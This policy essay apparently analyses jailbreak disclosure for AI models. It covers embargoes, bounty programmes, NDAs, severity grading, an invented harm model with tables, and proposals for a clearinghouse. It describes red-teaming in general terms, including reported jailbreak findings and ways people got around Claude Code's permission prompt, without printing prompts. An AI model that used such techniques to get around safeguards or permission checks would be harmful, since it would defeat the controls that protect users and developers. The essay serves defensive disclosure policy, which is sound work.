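An embargo is an agreed period in which a finding stays private while developers fix it. The reporter needs an acknowledgement to know when that period has started. In its general bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the policy covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and it directs people to report jailbreaks by email. It isn't clear whether the promise applies to those emails.

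Reporters and developers often disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. Gleave runs FAR.AI and has better contacts than most, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI yet dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's draft severity scale also gives developers an incentive to keep reporters quiet, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for discoverability, which lowers its severity grade.

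At the notice stage, the reporter currently does most of the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to send a separate report to each company. Barton-Cooper had to do this with his jailbreak. Anthropic has also promised to notify the appropriate US officials of significant jailbreaks, which presumably excludes minor ones, and to show them its reports on misuse before publication.

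Prompts and harmful answers may stay secret even after a fix. A software exploit loses most of its value once users install the patch, but a model's instructions for making a chemical weapon are just as dangerous after the developer patches the model. The prompt may also work on another company's model, on downloaded copies that nobody can patch, or, with small changes, on the patched model itself.

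Barton-Cooper made this compromise in his own publication. He published his success rates for each model and named the general kinds of technique he had combined, but he offers the full details only to affected developers and government AI safety institutes. Even the success rates carry some risk, because attackers can use them to choose which models to try first.

Withholding details also makes a severity grade hard to check, as happened with the Amazon report on Fable 5. A disclosure policy could make independent reviews, such as Moussouris's, routine and have someone other than the developer choose the reviewer.

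### When disclosure reduces harm

Publishing a jailbreak lets more people misuse it, but it also puts pressure on the developer to fix it sooner. Suppose that without disclosure the jailbreak causes harm at a rate r0 for a time T0, until a fix arrives. With disclosure, the rate is r1 and the time is T1. Disclosure reduces the total harm if

r1 × T1 < r0 × T0.

The numbers in this example are invented. A jailbreak that stays secret leads to 1 harmful use a month for 6 months, until the developer spots it in its own logs, or 6 in total. If the finder publishes it, there are 4 harmful uses a month, but the developer fixes it in 1 month, so the total is 4. Publication is better here, but it would be worse if the fix took 2 months, because the total would then be 8. Publication helps only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it raises the rate of harm.

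A private report can lead to less harm than publication or silence. The rate of harm stays at 1 a month, so if the developer again needs only 1 month for the fix, the total harm is 1. But a private report puts less pressure on the developer, and if the fix takes more than 4 months, it leads to more harm than publication.

The result changes a great deal if a patch stops only some of the harmful uses, or if the same technique works on several companies' models. The next table shows the number of harmful uses over a year, based on the same invented rates.

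| Case | Kept secret | Published at once | Reported privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, complete fix | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| One developer, patch stops half the harmful uses | 9 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Three developers, complete fixes | 18 | 52 | 3 |

In the second row, publication is by far the worst choice. The patch arrives after 1 month, but everyone who read about the technique can keep using it, at 2 harmful uses a month for the other 11 months. With these numbers, the patch would have to stop about 95% of harmful uses for publication to do less harm than secrecy. This assumes that readers don't lose interest in the technique, though many probably would.

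In the third row, one developer is embarrassed by publication and fixes the jailbreak within a month, while the other two still take six months. The private column's figures hold only if the reporter reaches all three developers and each fixes the jailbreak in a month. If the reporter tells only one, the total rises from 3 to 13. Most of the benefit of a private report therefore depends on notifying the other developers, the stage that current programmes handle worst.

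Nobody knows the real rates for any jailbreak, so a developer can't calculate the answer from the inequality, but can use it to see which facts would change a decision. An open-weight model is the extreme case. Copies already downloaded never get the fix, so T1 has no end, and a prompt that works on them may have to stay secret for as long as the model is worth misusing.

### Deadlines when a fix may be partial

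Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older norm in software security, under which a researcher accepts an embargo of a few months and may then publish. During the embargo, the researcher can still warn affected parties privately. The company has a reason to patch quickly because it can't extend the embargo indefinitely. In the model by Arora and colleagues, companies without a deadline patched too slowly.

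Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but its general policy asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for giving that permission.

A deadline for jailbreaks could be shorter than one for software, because a company that hosts its own model can give every user the new classifier at once. Anthropic announced its patch for Fable 5 after 18 days, though it had an unusually strong reason to be quick because its newest product was offline.

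It is hard to decide when a patch is finished, because it may miss altered versions of the reported prompt. A policy therefore has to define "fixed" by a test. It might require that the technique and a set of altered versions succeed less than 1% of the time when combined with dangerous requests. Someone other than the developer should write the altered versions, because the developer could pass the test by choosing easy ones.

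If the patch fails that test when the deadline arrives, publishing the prompt would give attackers a working jailbreak, but saying nothing would remove the pressure on the developer. A reasonable compromise is to disclose only that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is, and that the developer hasn't fixed it. This embarrasses the developer without revealing the technique, although it tells attackers that there is something to find.

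Timing is even harder when the same jailbreak works on several developers' models. Suppose five developers have the same weakness and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An embargo that waits for everyone would usually run past 90 days, and the slowest company would decide when the public hears. An embargo that ends with the first fix would expose the other four companies. A policy can avoid both problems by setting a date for releasing the high-level facts and keeping the prompt private until every major developer has passed the test, although some prompts would then never be released.

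### What developers offer now

| Programme | Who may report | Reward | What the reporter may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once both sides have agreed the timing |
| Anthropic, biological risks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI, biological risks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Very little, under a non-disclosure agreement |
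| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI vulnerability programmes | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Not applicable |

Anthropic opened its cyber programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, when Fable 5 returned in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it much more transparent than usual. People who report jailbreaks don't sign a non-disclosure agreement and can tell other affected developers about them. The programme doesn't pay, which probably discourages some of the specialists who spend weeks on a single technique. It covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

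Anthropic's bounty programme for biology has very different terms. Participants may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also can't reveal the test questions, the models they tested or details of the classifiers. Anthropic decides the reward at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric, and may publish whatever participants submit. In return, participants get free access to a copy of its latest model, with the safeguards in place, to practise on.

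OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme on 9 July and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants still have to sign an NDA. In the version for GPT-5.5, which launched in April, a winner had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, that version's NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

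Biology has a good reason to be more secretive than cybersecurity, because a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen. This justifies withholding the prompt and the answers, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't say that they found a universal jailbreak last year and that the company took four months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in secrecy better than risk does, since Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the government order had forced it to show that it could handle reports.

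The NDAs may also stop participants from warning other companies. Anthropic promises in its general policies never to restrict reports to other organisations, but the biology programme forbids disclosure outside the programme without consent. A cautious participant would follow the stricter rule, so a universal jailbreak that works on three companies' models might be reported only to the company that paid for it. In the invented example, that meant 13 harmful uses instead of 3.

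Anthropic has accepted the case for openness in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The partners' agreements originally included confidentiality terms. Techzine reports that the partners had asked for these, and that Anthropic later changed the agreements to let them share findings with other companies, regulators, the media and the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure. Representative Josh Gottheimer, quoted by Quartz (2026), argued that no contract should stop an organisation "from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He was talking about software flaws that Mythos finds, but his argument applies at least as well to a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model.

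People who won't sign an NDA have few good options. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on the forum Hacker News were largely critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty for similar reasons. One commenter who was interested in the subject wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stay away, but those who stay away may publish their findings on social media instead.

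The finder may also worry about being sued. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. The same policy invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but those who do can't be sure that the promise protects them. Getting harmful answers out of a model also usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

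OpenAI's public programme for safety flaws excludes jailbreaks too. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying it runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm instead. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they give a direct path to harming users and have a discrete remedy. The second condition is strange for jailbreaks, because the lack of a quick remedy could put a finding out of scope here, while Anthropic's draft scale treats it as a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe.

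### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says it "cares deeply" about jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. But it doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for problems with a model's content, because it thinks fixing them requires long-term work. It asks people to report these problems with the tools inside its products.

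Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough for a fix. They also tried Google's reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives no confirmation that anyone has received the report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the method that produced it. If Google's staff received only the answer, they could remove or study it but would have to work out the jailbreak themselves.

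Google has a reasonable case against paying for every jailbreak. Bounties work best when each report leads to a distinct fix, and a company that paid for every successful prompt might pay hundreds of people for small variations on one weakness. But a company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. If the fix takes years, the developer has even more reason to learn about the weakness early.

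Fear of lawsuits may also make companies reluctant to invite reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may explain why some of their jailbreak reports went unanswered. They point out that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm from AI, then backed away after public criticism. This shows that OpenAI thinks about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Reports could also go unanswered because safety teams are understaffed.

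The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme, and its C+ suggests that doing so has little effect on this grade, which also covers how well companies test their own models.

### Proposals for a shared system

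In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to make four changes immediately. First, NDAs should cover only harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers. Second, developers should publish their grading rubric and have an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Third, reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Fourth, companies should routinely share jailbreak data and fixes.

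OpenAI had already met part of the third request by making its biology programme permanent. For the fourth, an existing agreement lets members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. The public doesn't know how much they use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that. They also support Anthropic's draft severity scale, which is a step towards a public rubric but covers only cyber jailbreaks.

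For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would verify the researcher's identity, grade the finding and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then run a limited embargo, help the researcher publish with credit, and pay a bounty from a fund the developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Both authors work in the field that would benefit from such a system, but anyone who reports a jailbreak from outside a developer does face the burdens they describe.

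The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software flaws among affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI is the closest match to the proposed clearinghouse so far. Barton-Cooper and Gleave caution that it is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to take part. CERT/CC can pass a report to Google or SpaceXAI, but it can't make either company fix the jailbreak.

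CNAS would give the central role to the US government. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce and grade the jailbreaks, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. The two agencies would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A government process has some powers that a voluntary one lacks. For example, if a jailbreak enabled attacks on power companies, officials could help those companies strengthen their systems while the developer worked on a patch.

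The government proposal also has drawbacks. The National Security Agency both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Developers in other countries may not want to tell it about weaknesses in their models. American developers have a more immediate worry, because in June a report that reached the government led to an export order within days. Unless officials commit to a graded response in advance, a company may prefer to fix a minor jailbreak quietly.

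A US executive order of 2 June 2026 had already established an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to participate. Anthropic's description of the clearinghouse doesn't mention jailbreaks, so the clearinghouse may handle software flaws that AI models find but not prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

### What to do with minor findings

Most reward programmes exclude minor jailbreaks. OpenAI, for example, won't consider rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. An older version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as finding a software flaw that a public scanner also finds. Those rules might have excluded Amazon's technique.

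Excluding minor jailbreaks keeps the workload down. If a developer receives 400 reports a month and each takes three hours to reproduce and grade, the work takes 1,200 hours a month, enough for seven or eight full-time staff. Most of that time would go to jailbreaks that hardly matter.

But under these rules, a jailbreak's value depends on the answer it produced. A responsible person who finds a new technique may test it only on something harmless, but they would have to ask the model for something dangerous to get a reward. A better policy would accept the harmless example and have the developer's staff, or an automated system, try the same technique on dangerous requests. If that took 15 minutes per report and 5% of reports needed the full three hours, the monthly total would fall from 1,200 hours to 160, about one person's work. The automated check would miss some dangerous techniques,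 so the developer would also need to examine a random sample of the remaining reports by hand.

If a technique passes this check and still looks minor, the developer can patch it immediately, patch it later along with others, record it, or publish it.

An immediate patch is safest if the grade might be wrong. It also makes sense when the technique is already public, because people can start altering it the same day. But a developer that did this for every minor report would wrongly block more requests, as Anthropic's patch for Amazon's technique did, and take staff away from the reports that matter.

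Batching minor findings lets the developer retrain and test its classifier less often. The developer collects findings for a few weeks, trains one new classifier on all of them, and checks once for wrongly blocked requests. Training on several related techniques together may also help the classifier learn what they have in common. However, somebody could use one of the techniques to cause serious harm before the next update. With monthly batches, a technique waits about two weeks on average, which seems acceptable if it has already failed to get answers to dangerous requests.

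Anthropic already does something similar with software. Its coding tool, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands, and people had found various ways around the prompt. In its general bug bounty policy, Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix and will probably close as duplicates any reports that fix will cover. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it may discourage reporters who found a distinct route and get neither payment nor credit. A batching policy for jailbreaks should therefore at least tell reporters which batch their finding went into.

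Logging a minor finding without patching it blocks no innocent requests. The developer can rerun the whole log when it releases a more capable model, in case a technique now unlocks something worse. Graders can also use the log to spot findings that are dangerous in combination. A log of 200 findings contains 19,900 pairs, too many to check by hand, so the developer would need to automate the search or test only pairs of techniques that do different jobs in an attack.

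A log of unpatched jailbreaks is useful only if somebody reviews it later. Anyone who steals it gets a list of techniques that still work. If one of them contributes to a serious attack, a plaintiff could use the log as evidence that the developer knew about the technique and did not patch it, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer no log. A law or clearinghouse rule that protected companies for keeping such records in good faith would reduce some of that legal risk, but it could also protect a company that kept thorough records without fixing any of the problems.

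Publishing the technique gives the finder credit and lets other developers test for it without waiting for a private notice. For a truly minor jailbreak, the benefit and harm of disclosure may both look close to zero, but the technique may do more damage on a model with weaker safeguards, and publication can't be undone. Before agreeing to publish, the developer should at least test whether the technique gets other companies' models to answer dangerous requests, which requires those companies' cooperation or a clearinghouse.

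Publishing statistics is much safer, because attackers would learn little from them. A developer could report each quarter how many minor findings it received, grouped by type of technique, how many it patched, and how many later turned up in severe jailbreaks. Researchers would get data on how often a minor jailbreak leads to a severe one, which they currently have to guess from a handful of cases.
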